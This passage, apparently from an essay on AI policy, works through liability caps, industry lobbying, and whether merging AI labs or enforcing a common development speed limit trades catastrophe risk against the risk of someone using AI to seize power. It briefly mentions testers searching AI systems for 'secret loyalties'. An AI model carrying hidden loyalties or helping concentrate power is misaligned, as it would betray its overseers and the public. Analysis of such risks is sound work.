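In the launch example at the beginning, owners who could lose at most 500 billion dollars launched if the added risk of a 5 trillion dollar accident was below 0.4 per cent. If the company persuades legislators to cap its liability at 50 billion dollars, its owners will accept any added risk below 4 per cent. At 4 per cent, the expected harm to everyone is 200 billion dollars. The company can spend part of the extra profit on persuading legislators to keep the cap.

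This cycle can break. In 2026 the industry's spending drew more attention to AI regulation, when voters were already worried about data centres and hacking. But public anger may fade before Congress has written a law, while an owner with billions at stake can keep paying lobbyists for years. Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028.

The danger of concentrated power is also a reason against some ways of ending the race. In Gan's model, merging all the labs lowers the risk of catastrophe as much as a common rule does. But a merger would also give the merged lab's leaders the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. Suppose a merger would cut the risk of a catastrophic accident from 10 to 4 per cent, while the risk that someone uses AI to seize power would rise from 1 to 5 per cent. Because the accident risk falls by 6 points and the seizure risk rises by 4, the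 merger is worthwhile only if a seizure of power is less than 1.5 times as bad as an accident. A single government project raises the same problem, except that a president or a general would be in charge.

A common rule on the speed of AI development leaves the labs separate, but someone has to enforce it. An agency that can inspect every lab and decide who may use large numbers of chips would be useful to a president who wanted to control AI himself. The rule might also protect today's leading labs from newcomers, which is the cartel problem the subscribers raised in court.

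On the other hand, a slower pace would give testers more time to find secret loyalties. It could also keep any one lab from gaining abilities the others could not match. Much therefore depends on who enforces the slower pace. If inspectors also reported to Congress and the courts, a president who wanted to misuse them would have more people to win over.
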